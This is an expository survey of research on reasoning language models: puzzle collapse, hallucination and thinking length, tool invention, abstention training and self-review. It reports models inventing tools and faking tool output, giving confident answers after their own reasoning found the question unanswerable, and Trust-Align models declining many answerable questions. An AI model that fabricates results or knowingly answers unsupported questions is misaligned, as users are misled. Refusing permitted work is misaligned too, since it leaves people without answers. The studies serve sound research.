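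Gekhman and colleagues found that the useful part of a chain of thought can be short. They took the related facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had recalled while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning turned off. This short list recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, measured by the chance of at least one right answer in many attempts.

The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether longer thinking generally produces more errors on such questions. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test of how models respond when they lack the relevant knowledge, found that reasoning models hallucinated more than other models, but that a larger reasoning budget did not increase the rate. Contrary to the results of Zhao and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low. But at medium and high effort the model often reached its token limit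 while still reasoning. An unfinished response may contain no false answer to count, which may partly explain the lower rate.

*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) found that when thinking was switched on, Qwen3 models gave wrong answers to some trivia questions they had answered correctly without it. Thinking may still improve accuracy overall if it corrects more answers than it spoils.

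In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), Qwen3 models also located false statements in a text more accurately and corrected them better with thinking on. On one test they gave fewer "uncertain" verdicts, which resembles the tendency to answer more questions, but in this case they also caught more of the errors.

The effect of longer thinking depends heavily on whether the model can search for evidence. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions that require tracking down obscure documents. With a search tool, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its rate of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, it wrote nearly 20 times as much reasoning with no gain in accuracy, and its rate of wrong answers rose by over 10 percentage points.

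### Puzzles with many steps

If a puzzle states all its rules, a lack of information can't explain a model's failure to solve it. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, used four such puzzles and made them harder one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

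The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. They found three ranges of difficulty:

- On easy puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the right solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones.
- On moderately hard puzzles, the reasoning models did better, and their lead grew with difficulty.
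- On the hardest puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to around zero.

The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but began to write less as they neared the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed, even though most had plenty of token budget left. Giving them the correct method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' ability to reason had a fundamental limit.

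*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed out a serious mistake in the original study, which had marked models wrong for failing to solve an impossible puzzle. The puzzle was to ferry pairs of people across a river, and it has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Apple's team later dropped these cases, but noted that most models already failed with three pairs, when the solution takes only 11 moves.

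Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens, or stopped early to keep their answers short. At ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for the 4,095 moves that 12 disks require, but not for the 8,191 that 13 do. As Lawsen acknowledges, though, most models failed with fewer than nine disks. Stopping early doesn't explain those failures well either, because Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255.

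A third explanation is that small errors add up. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, calculated that a model with 99.99% accuracy on each move would complete the 13-disk puzzle only 44% of the time. This could explain failures on very long solutions, but not the collapse at eight disks. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle nearly every time. Even if its success rate was only 95%, it got about 99.8% of individual moves right. At that rate, it should have solved the eight-disk puzzle about 66% of the time, but it almost never did. Its error rate per move must therefore have risen with the size of the puzzle.

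The strongest replies changed how the models could answer. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, whereas listing all 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000. Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics, but the result suggests that the models knew the method and failed at carrying it out move by move.

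Khan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with OpenAI's o4-mini and the river puzzle. Using text alone, the model failed with five pairs, and in some runs it confidently answered that solvable puzzles were impossible. When it could run Python code, it solved a version with 20 pairs and a boat for four, but only after its simulation exposed a mistake in its first plan. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had the same tool but failed to detect the flaw in its plan and gave an invalid solution.

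These examples show that the collapse depended heavily on the text-only format, and most people with a puzzle of this size would let the model write code. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test reasoning itself, and that a tool can hide a lack of understanding. Their experiment did find a limit on how many steps those models could carry out unaided. But o4-mini's claim that solvable puzzles were impossible would be unreliable in any format, since a reliable model would have said that it couldn't find a solution.

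Models can now execute far more steps unaided. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 added up over 2,000 values in a single response, which would have been far beyond the models in Apple's study. Quanta Magazine also compares the reported collapse with the gold medals that reasoning models later won at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Apple's experiment is only indirect evidence about thinking length, because the researchers let the models decide when to stop. We don't know whether more thinking would have delayed the collapse.

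### When more thinking helps

*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that models become unstable and start to repeat themselves when made to think past the length at which their accuracy peaks. It also describes cases in which a model reached the right answer, abandoned it while checking it, and reasoned at greater length to a wrong one.

Models are poor at judging for themselves how long to reason. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* reports that they can write tens or even hundreds of times more than necessary on trivial problems, and may keep reasoning even when told to answer directly or given the correct answer. They can also give up on good ideas too soon. *The Deterministic Horizon* cites a study in which wrong answers to hard questions used 225% more tokens than correct ones and contained 418% more switches between approaches. A rational agent would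 stop when further thought was no longer worth the time, but these models often stop too early or too late.

Limiting how long a model thinks can make it more reliable. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on questions about what other people believe or intend. The models failed more often when they reasoned for longer. Capping the number of thinking tokens reduced this problem, so at least some of the extra thinking was causing failures, and the pattern wasn't only due to harder questions prompting longer reasoning. The models also often started from the multiple-choice options and looked for ways to justify one. Making them work out an answer before they looked at the options reduced this bias.

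The effect of extra thinking therefore depends on the task and on how much thinking the model has already done.

| Kind of task | Switching thinking on | Making it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Maths and puzzles of moderate difficulty | Usually a clear gain | Gains up to a peak, then none or a loss |
| Facts the model has stored but can't recall at once | Often a large gain | Little further gain |
| Facts the model doesn't know | No real gain in accuracy; errors may rise or fall | Often more wrong answers, because the model declines less |
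| Research with a search tool | Not tested here | More right answers and fewer wrong ones |
| Easy questions with misleading details | Can do harm | Harms some models and not others |
| Patterns that are hard to put into words | Harmed most models tested in 2024 | Not tested here |

Extra thinking helps most when the model has something to work with, such as rules to apply, facts to recall or documents to search. It also needs a way to tell good reasoning from bad. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly finds that extra computation works best when a model explores different approaches and there is a reliable way to choose between them. Without such a check, more thinking may only add mistakes.

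## Experiments that train a model to reason, or to decline to answer

Training experiments can show where a model's tendencies come from, unlike experiments that only change how long a trained model thinks. They can also test the prediction that rewarding only correct answers during training makes a model decline to answer less often, and that rewarding it for declining reverses the change.

### Inventing tools

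Language models increasingly use tools, which are programs they can call to do things such as look up the weather. The prompt lists the available tools, and the model writes a request in a set format. If no listed tool suits the task, a reliable model responds that none fits. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make up a tool instead.

They chose 296 tools, had a language model write two user requests for each, and removed any request that a model could partly answer from general knowledge. They then tested models in two conditions:

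- No tool is available. The user asks the model to use a particular tool, such as one that finds a restaurant's address, but the prompt lists no tools at all.
- Only an irrelevant tool is available. The user might ask about the weather when the only tool on the list is a calculator.

A model fails if it invents a tool or misuses the irrelevant one. The first condition is slightly unfair, because a user who names a tool implies that it exists. But a model that accepts this usually has to make up the tool's output too, which a user could easily mistake for a real result.

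Yin and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a conversational model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters. They trained it to reason on tasks that require tools, using the same group-scoring method as DeepSeek, and tested it every 100 training steps. Its score on the tool tasks rose steadily, and so did its failure rate in both conditions.

To check whether the model had just picked up a habit of calling tools, the researchers trained the original model on school maths problems, without tools. Its failure rate again rose in both conditions as its maths improved. This is the study's most important result, because training unrelated to tools still made the model more likely to invent them.

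Another experiment compared two copies of the model trained on the same tool tasks with the same reward. One had to write out its reasoning before calling a tool, while the other called tools directly.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Failed with no tool | Failed with an irrelevant tool | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
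| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| The same, after corrective training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the increase more to the reasoning step than to reinforcement learning in general. However, the copy that reasoned also learned much more, with its score rising by 0.23 compared with 0.06 for the other copy. With no tool available, its failure rate rose by 55 percentage points. If failures had risen in proportion to the score, the rise would have been about 25 points. The extra learning could therefore explain part of the gap between the copies, but probably not all of it.

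After the training, the model invented more imaginary tools, but its score on a separate test of using real tools rose from 13.6 to 23.5. Its score on a standard test of following instructions fell only slightly, from 62.4 to 59.8.

Models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 also failed more often than ordinary models of the same size. With no tool available, the failure rate was 74.3% for the Qwen reasoning model and 34.8% for the ordinary one. For a pair based on Meta's Llama, the rates were 96.3% and 62.5%. This comparison is weaker because DeepSeek built its Qwen model from a version specialized in maths, so the two Qwen models differ in more than reasoning.

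In the newer Qwen3 models, the effect was much smaller when no tool was available. Turning thinking on raised the failure rate from 4.1% to 5.4% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.1% to 8.8% in the 32-billion-parameter one. With an irrelevant tool available, the smaller model's rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. Although Qwen3 models have been trained to reason, with no tool available they failed far less often than Qwen2.5 did before it had any reasoning training. Teaching a model to reason therefore does not inevitably lead to high rates of invented tools.

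Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the model that failed 90.2% of the time. Telling the model not to use tools that the prompt didn't provide lowered the rate only to 87.5%. The second remedy, direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of responses so that it becomes more likely to give the better one. In some pairs the tool was missing and the better response said so. The researchers also included pairs in which the tool was available and the better response used it, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. This training lowered the failure rate much more, but the model's score on the tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

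*The Reasoning Trap* tested only two remedies, too few to support its claim that such a loss is unavoidable. The corrected model also still did better on the tool tasks than the original, though it invented tools more often.

### Questions that have no answer

A missing tool is only one reason to decline. Someone might ask how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without saying what the dog weighs. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, assembled more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones for comparison. They sorted the reasons for declining into six groups:

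- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the background information lacks a necessary detail;
- the user's intention is unclear.

The researchers made some of the questions themselves by taking maths and science problems and deleting everything before the final question.

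They counted a response as an abstention if it avoided a definite answer, for example by expressing uncertainty or pointing out what was missing. A small language model applied this rule, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled. The main measure was

abstention recall = unanswerable questions on which the model abstained ÷ all unanswerable questions

The researchers also checked how often abstentions were appropriate, and found that models rarely declined questions they should have answered.

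To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from. The reasoning models were DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model, based on Llama 3.3, and s1.1, based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B. Abstention recall fell by an average of 24%. It fell even on maths and science questions, where reasoning training had made the models more accurate. The judge's mistakes are unlikely to explain the drop, since random mistakes tend to make two models look more alike.

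Both of these reasoning models learned by imitating chains of thought from stronger models, so no answer checker rewarded them for lucky guesses. They may still have learned from those chains to always give an answer.

A second comparison looked at reinforcement learning directly. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1, published a copy of the model from each stage of its training. The first two stages taught it to follow instructions and to give responses that people prefer, and they increased abstention on most kinds of question. The last stage rewarded checkable answers to maths problems and instructions, and it reduced abstention. This fits the theory well, except that abstention on questions that lacked a necessary detail had already dropped sharply in the first stage, when the model was only imitating examples. The researchers suspect that those examples included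 few such questions.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt told the model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models also declined less often after training, and ended up at 0% or 1% on the same word problems.

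### Paying a model to say "I don't know"

Song and colleagues then repeated the training with one change. They replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini had written by deleting or blurring a key fact, adding an impossible condition, asking about something the problem never mentioned, or removing the question. One problem about the whole numbers from 1 to 2015, for example, became a problem about "some positive integers". The rewards were as follows:

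| | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable problem | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unanswerable problem | not possible | 0 | 1 |

Suppose that a model gives a probability of q to a problem being unanswerable, and has a chance p of solving it if it is answerable. Then

expected reward from answering = (1 − q) × p

expected reward from declining = q

Declining earns more reward on average when q is greater than p ÷ (1 + p). If the model would solve an answerable version of the problem 70% of the time, it should decline when the probability that something is missing is above 41%. If it would succeed only 10% of the time, the threshold falls to just over 9%. This reward teaches a model to look for gaps, but it also encourages the model to avoid very hard problems.

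The table compares ordinary reasoning training with the version that included unanswerable problems.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined | Standard maths problems right | 2023 competition problems right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
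| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

Three of the four models learned to decline with little or no loss of accuracy on the standard problems. Accuracy fell more on the competition problems, but there were only 40 of those, so a fall of 8 percentage points is about three problems. The smallest model barely changed when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable. With 30%, it declined about 90% of the unanswerable questions in the tests and was no less accurate on the answerable ones. With 50%, most of the models became less accurate. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy, for instance, fell from about 55% to 45%.

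Some of the loss may come from flawed training data. Song and colleagues checked by hand 300 of the problems o3-mini had altered and found that only 87% were unanswerable. Training on the others would have rewarded the model for declining problems it could have solved.

The training also made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct decline more often outside maths. It went from declining 9% to declining 99% of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live. Song and colleagues take this to mean that the model had learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge. But all their answerable test questions were maths or science problems to be worked out, so we don't know whether the model also began to decline answerable factual questions, though the 99% rate is high enough to suspect that it did.

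"I don't know" is also a crude signal, because it treats a model that is 45% sure in the same way as one with no idea. A reward can instead pay for honest confidence. Suppose that a model must state a confidence c with every answer, and that r is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

reward = r − (c − r)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. If the model's true chance of being right is p, its expected reward is highest when it states c = p. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average by saying "60%", but only 0.20 by saying "100%". The first term rewards correct answers. Without it, a model could get a perfect score by always giving wrong answers and stating a confidence of 0%. The reward that Song and colleagues used ignores confidence, so their results can't show how well this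 alternative would work.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model might fail to decline a question because it doesn't detect that anything is missing, or because it does and answers anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found signs of the second. Their judge found many more expressions of doubt when it evaluated the chains of thought as well as the final answers, though the final answers were definite.

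Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five open reasoning models on 1,000 of the altered maths problems, with explicit permission to say "I don't know". Some failures were invented answers. In others, the model kept repeating its reasoning until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens. The researchers interrupted these repetitive chains at points where the model had written "wait" and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases, the model correctly declined at such a point.

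They also trained a simple classifier to tell answerable from unanswerable problems using only the model's internal activations. The classifier became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end it was right more than 80% of the time for most models. Reasoning therefore seems to help a model detect that a problem is flawed, even if the model then fails to act on it.

Liu and colleagues used this signal to steer a model, as it reasoned, towards declining. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama model then declined 60.9% of the unanswerable problems, up from 16.9%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 62.0% to 60.9%. The steering didn't change the model's parameters, so the model must already have had the ability to decline.

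Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, measured how often a model's reasoning identifies a problem with a question but the model answers anyway. They tested Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, on 404 unanswerable questions. They used a second model, which was not shown the final answers, to check whether each chain of thought explicitly identified a problem with the question. It did for 316 questions (78%), but Qwen3-4B still gave an unsupported answer to 135 of them (42.7%). Those 135 cases made up over 60% of its failures.

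One of the questions was how much six weeks of physical therapy cost a man at $125 an hour. The model noted that the number and length of his sessions were missing, and concluded that there wasn't enough information. It then reasoned that the user probably expected a number, assumed one hour a week, and answered $750.

This fails the rationality standard of acting on one's own conclusions, but only mildly, because the model told the user what it had assumed. The scoring for the maths questions also counted a formula with an unknown in it as a failure, though a formula is sometimes the most helpful response. So the 42.7% figure includes some answers that wouldn't have misled anyone.

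### Ten updates on one payphone problem

If a model already notices what is missing, it may need very little training to act on it. Li and Gu used a single problem. It says that the price of a phone call drops to $0.20 a minute after 16 minutes, and asks how much a 36-minute call would cost. The original version began by giving the price of the first 16 minutes as $0.25 a minute, which makes the problem easy:

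16 × $0.25 + 20 × $0.20 = $8

Without that sentence, the last 20 minutes still cost $4, but the first 16 could cost anything.

The training used two copies of the same model. The teacher copy, whose parameters stayed fixed, got a short instruction to answer a question if the given information was enough and to abstain if it wasn't. The student copy got no instruction. For each update, the student wrote 32 attempts at the payphone problem. At every token of each attempt, the program compared the probabilities that the two copies gave to the next token:

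difference = sum, over all possible next tokens, of student's probability × log (student's probability ÷ teacher's probability)

It then adjusted the student's parameters to shrink the average difference. Suppose the student has just written that the first price is missing. It gives a probability of 80% to a word that begins an assumption and 20% to one that begins a refusal, while the teacher gives them 30% and 70%. The difference is 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.7), or about 0.53, so the student moves towards refusing. Where the two copies agree, the difference is zero and nothing changes. The method needs no correct answers or reward, because the student only learns to behave as it would with the instruction.

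After ten updates, the researchers tested the student, still without the instruction, on 744 questions about maths, history and science.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions right | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Original, with the instruction in the prompt | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
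| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

The model handled about 158 more of the 404 unanswerable questions correctly and got about 12 fewer of the 340 answerable ones right. Nearly all of that loss came from declining questions it should have answered. If a correct refusal counts as much as a right answer, this model is better for users when more than about 8% of their questions are unanswerable. Below that share, the original model with the instruction in the prompt would do better.

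Li and Gu also tested whether the missing price caused the effect. When they trained the model on the complete version of the payphone problem, it declined 45.8% of unanswerable questions, about the same as before training. Training on problems that lacked information but contained no numbers did work, such as one that asks which decision an unspecified policy requires. The payphone problem gave the best result of the seven unanswerable maths problems they tried, and two of the others had almost no effect.

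The student detected gaps slightly more often than before, in 356 cases instead of 316. The bigger change was that it gave an unsupported answer in only 16 of those 356 cases, or 4.5%. A classifier trained on the original model's activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions just as well in the student, which suggests that the training changed the decision to answer more than the ability to detect a gap.

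The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 improved by almost as much. The 1.7-billion-parameter version did best after four updates and then became too cautious. With more training, the larger models also gradually made more unnecessary refusals on hard science questions, where not knowing an answer can look much like missing information. The method works only if a model already responds to an instruction to abstain, because otherwise the teacher provides no abstentions to learn from.

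### Declining too much

It is harder for a model to tell that a fact is missing from its own knowledge than to notice that a price is missing from a question. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, tested this with the video game Minecraft, which regularly gains new features. They collected pages from the game's wiki as they stood in March 2025 and wrote 700 questions that those pages answer. They wrote another 300 about details of features that the wiki documented only later, such as how much protection copper horse armour gives. For each question, the model received five passages from the March 2025 pages and could also use what it had learned in training.

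The researchers included three models that other teams had trained to abstain, and compared each with the model it was trained from. Trust-Align was trained to answer only from supplied documents, using pairs of better and worse responses. Abstain-R1 was trained by reinforcement learning to answer "I don't know" and explain what information is missing.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on all answerable questions |
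|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

(The approximate figures follow from each model's accuracy on the questions it attempted.)

Both Trust-Align models declined more than half of the questions they should have tried, and their accuracy fell by more than half. They also weren't good at choosing which questions to decline. The 3-billion-parameter version declined 395 answerable questions, on which the model it was trained from scored 43.2%, not much below that model's average of 49.1%. The training made the model more reluctant to answer in general but taught it little about when it would be wrong.

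Trust-Align trains models to decline when the documents don't contain the answer, even if they could answer from memory, but Thakur and colleagues count that as a mistake. This mismatch can explain only part of the result, because for 91% of the answerable questions, the five passages included the one the question was based on.

Abstain-R1 lost much less, but most of its improvement came from its special prompt. With the same prompt, the untrained model declined 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones. Training raised the rate of declining unanswerable questions by 12 percentage points and lowered the rate of attempting answerable ones by about 3, which is a reasonable trade-off.

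Thakur and colleagues conclude that such training moves a model along the trade-off between declining and answering without improving the trade-off. That seems right for these three models in this setting. The payphone experiment probably turned out better because Qwen3-4B could already detect most of the gaps, so the training only had to change how it responded to them. When a model can't tell what it doesn't know, pushing it to decline more will mostly make it decline at random.

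### Whether the reasoning or the training is to blame

The best evidence that reasoning itself makes models less reliable is the experiment with two copies of Qwen2.5, in which the copy that reasoned before calling tools invented tools far more often. *DECLINECRAFT* compared 13 models with thinking on and off. When the models had no passages to read, thinking made 8 of them significantly less likely to decline questions they couldn't answer, and none more likely. The rate of declining fell by 14 percentage points on average.

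Over half of the lost admissions turned into denials. With thinking on, Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armour was not a recognized item and would therefore give 0 points of protection. The right answer is 4. Thakur and colleagues treat such denials as failures, since a model can't know what the game has added since its training. The result changes if denials count as declining to answer.

When the models were given passages to read, reasoning barely changed the average rate of correct refusals. It raised the rate by 11.6 points in the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same amount in the other seven. The gains in the Qwen3 models suggest that reasoning is not harmful in itself.

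The evidence that training is responsible seems stronger to me. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, both versions of each model reasoned before answering, but changing a tenth of the training problems raised the share of unanswerable word problems that Qwen2.5-7B declined from 1% to 81%. The student in the payphone experiment also kept reasoning, and declined far more often than before. Reasoning seems to help a model find the gap in a question. The error comes at the end of the reasoning, when a model trained only on problems with answers gives an answer anyway.

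Reasoning probably makes this habit worse, because it lets a model invent an assumption and then argue for it. That would explain why the copy of Qwen2.5 that reasoned did so much worse than the one that didn't, even though both had the same reward. To separate the effect of reasoning from that of the reward, someone would have to train four copies of a model, with and without reasoning, and with and without a reward for declining. Yin and colleagues varied the reasoning and Song and colleagues varied the reward, but they used different tasks, so their results can't be treated as a single experiment.

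Parts of training other than the reward also affect whether a model declines to answer. The two reasoning models in *AbstentionBench* learned by imitation to answer too readily, and Tülu 3 got worse at spotting missing details before its reinforcement learning began. A developer who wants a model to decline when it should has to include unanswerable questions at every stage, and similar-looking answerable ones so that the model learns the difference.

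*DECLINECRAFT* includes some large models in its comparison of thinking on and off, but the evidence on training comes from small, open models. Most of them have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest has 70 billion. The leading companies don't release copies of their models from before and after reasoning training, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on them. Commercial reasoning models can decline to answer, as GPT-5-mini did on most SimpleQA questions. Among the small models, the one with 1.5 billion parameters needed three times as many unanswerable problems as the larger ones before it learned to decline, so the effects could be quite different in the much larger models that most people use.

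## Experiments in which models review their own answers

Reasoning models often notice what is wrong with a question and answer it anyway, so it seems natural to ask them to review their answers. A developer can automate this, and it requires only a second response. But some researchers have concluded from early experiments that self-review makes models perform worse.

### How review can lower accuracy

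The best-known of these experiments is in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, for which Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticize the answer and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy barely changed on these problems, but it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round on multiple-choice questions about common sense. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, so a model asked to reconsider may switch to one of them.

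Huang and colleagues found two reasons to distrust earlier studies that reported gains from review. Some studies used an answer key to stop the review as soon as the answer was right, so the review could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. With such a key, GPT-4's score on the maths problems rose to 97.5%. Other studies left useful instructions out of the first prompt and supplied them only at the review stage. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt of one writing task, the model scored 81.8% without review and 75.1% with it.

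Review raises a model's score only if the model corrects more wrong answers than it makes right answers wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. On review, it corrects 30% of its wrong answers, which is 60, and makes 10% of its right answers wrong, which is 80. Its score falls to 780. The score falls even though the model is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one, because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

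Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the general formula, where A is the accuracy before review:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × repair rate − A × spoiling rate

The change is zero when A equals the repair rate divided by the sum of the two rates. In the example, that is 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 75%.

| Right before review, out of 1,000 | Wrong answers repaired (30%) | Right answers spoiled (10%) | Right after review |
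|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 150 | 50 | 600 |
| 750 | 75 | 75 | 750 |
| 800 | 60 | 80 | 780 |
| 950 | 15 | 95 | 870 |

A way of reviewing answers that helps a weak model can therefore make a strong one less accurate. A model that is 95% accurate and corrects 30% of its errors becomes more accurate only if it changes fewer than about 1.6% of its right answers to wrong ones.

Zhang tested 29 open models on up to three tasks each. Reviewing their own answers made the models less accurate in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of the 28 that used yes-or-no questions about a text. On those questions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model corrected 122 wrong answers and changed 159 right answers to wrong ones. More forceful instructions to switch answers led to more new errors than corrections.

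The 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 25.5 percentage points on school maths after reviewing its answers, but it started at only 17.4%, which suggests that the first prompt was poor. It changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 35% of its wrong answers. At those rates, a model that started above about 65% would have lost accuracy.

### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

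To correct itself deliberately, a model must detect that its answer is wrong, locate the mistake and repair it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes separately from repairing them. They collected 2,186 chains of thought from Google's PaLM 2 on tasks such as sorting words, and marked the first mistake in each, mostly by hand. People with no special expertise almost always agreed on where that mistake was. GPT-4, the best model tested, correctly located the mistake or correctly reported that there was none only 52.9% of the time.

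The researchers then supplied the location of the mistake. They kept the steps before it, had PaLM 2 write a different step in its place and let the model continue from there. On puzzles about tracking swapped objects, this corrected 44% of the wrong answers. Restarting from a random step corrected 20%, so part of the gain came from having a second try, but restarting at the mistake more than doubled the share corrected.

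Some chains of reasoning reach the right answer despite a mistake. Even when the mistake was correctly located, rewriting these chains turned 3 of the 45 right answers on these puzzles into wrong ones. Tyen and colleagues calculated that, at these rates, review would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower the accuracy of a model that started at 99% to 92.8%.

A model that detects more of its errors does not necessarily repair more of them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested three older models on school maths. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its wrong solutions but repaired only 27% of them. Claude 3 Haiku detected 10% and repaired 29%. It could repair more than it detected because a model that solves a problem again may get it right without noticing its first mistake.

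When Li gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku their own guesses about where the mistake was, their repair rates fell to 15% and 13%. A wrong location may be worse than none, because it directs the model to a step that was correct. The third model, from DeepSeek, did better with hints, but it had made only 30 errors. Giving a model the location can also help less than it did for Tyen and colleagues. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a model repaired 16.9% of its wrong answers when it was told only that they were wrong, and 19.9% when it was also given approximate locations.

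Li measured detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. False alarms matter at least as much, because they lead a model to change right answers. *LUCID* (2026) found many false alarms when GPT-5-mini checked solutions to maths problems step by step. In the last fifth of each solution, the model rejected 40.1% of the steps but only 7.9% were unsound, so at least four in five of its rejections were mistaken. It was well calibrated on the early steps and rejected a larger share as the solutions went on.

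### Writing test questions under rules

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models a more open-ended task. Each model had to produce four new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem. A valid question had to be clear and fairly simple, have a single right answer and a tempting wrong one, and not copy a question from the existing tests. The models invented their questions in half of the sessions and picked existing trick questions from elsewhere in the other half.

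Three language models judged every question, and a question failed if any of them found a fault. The model that wrote the question then explained the failure, wrote advice to itself and tried again. The researchers compared three forms of this advice with a plain request to replace the failed questions.

| Task | Valid at first | Valid after revision | Retries that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing questions | 17.2% | 28.1% | about 13% |
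| Picking existing questions | 28.9% | 60.2% | about 44% |
| Both | 23.0% | 44.1% | about 27% |

(The last column follows from the other two.)

Weatherhead and colleagues attribute the gains mostly to chance, since a model that tries again will sometimes succeed. That fits the invented questions, where retries succeeded less often than first attempts, but it fits the existing questions less well, because retries there succeeded much more often. Learning that a particular riddle had failed probably helped the models rule it out. Two of the three forms of advice did no better than the plain request, and the third, a written explanation of the failure, did slightly better.

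Of the 567 retries that failed, 85.4% failed in the same way as before. A few kinds of failure were so common that the rate would have been 74.7% by chance, but the difference of about 11 percentage points is well beyond what chance would produce. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads and incorrectly wrote that it was not part of the test. On its second attempt, it chose the riddle again and gave the same justification.

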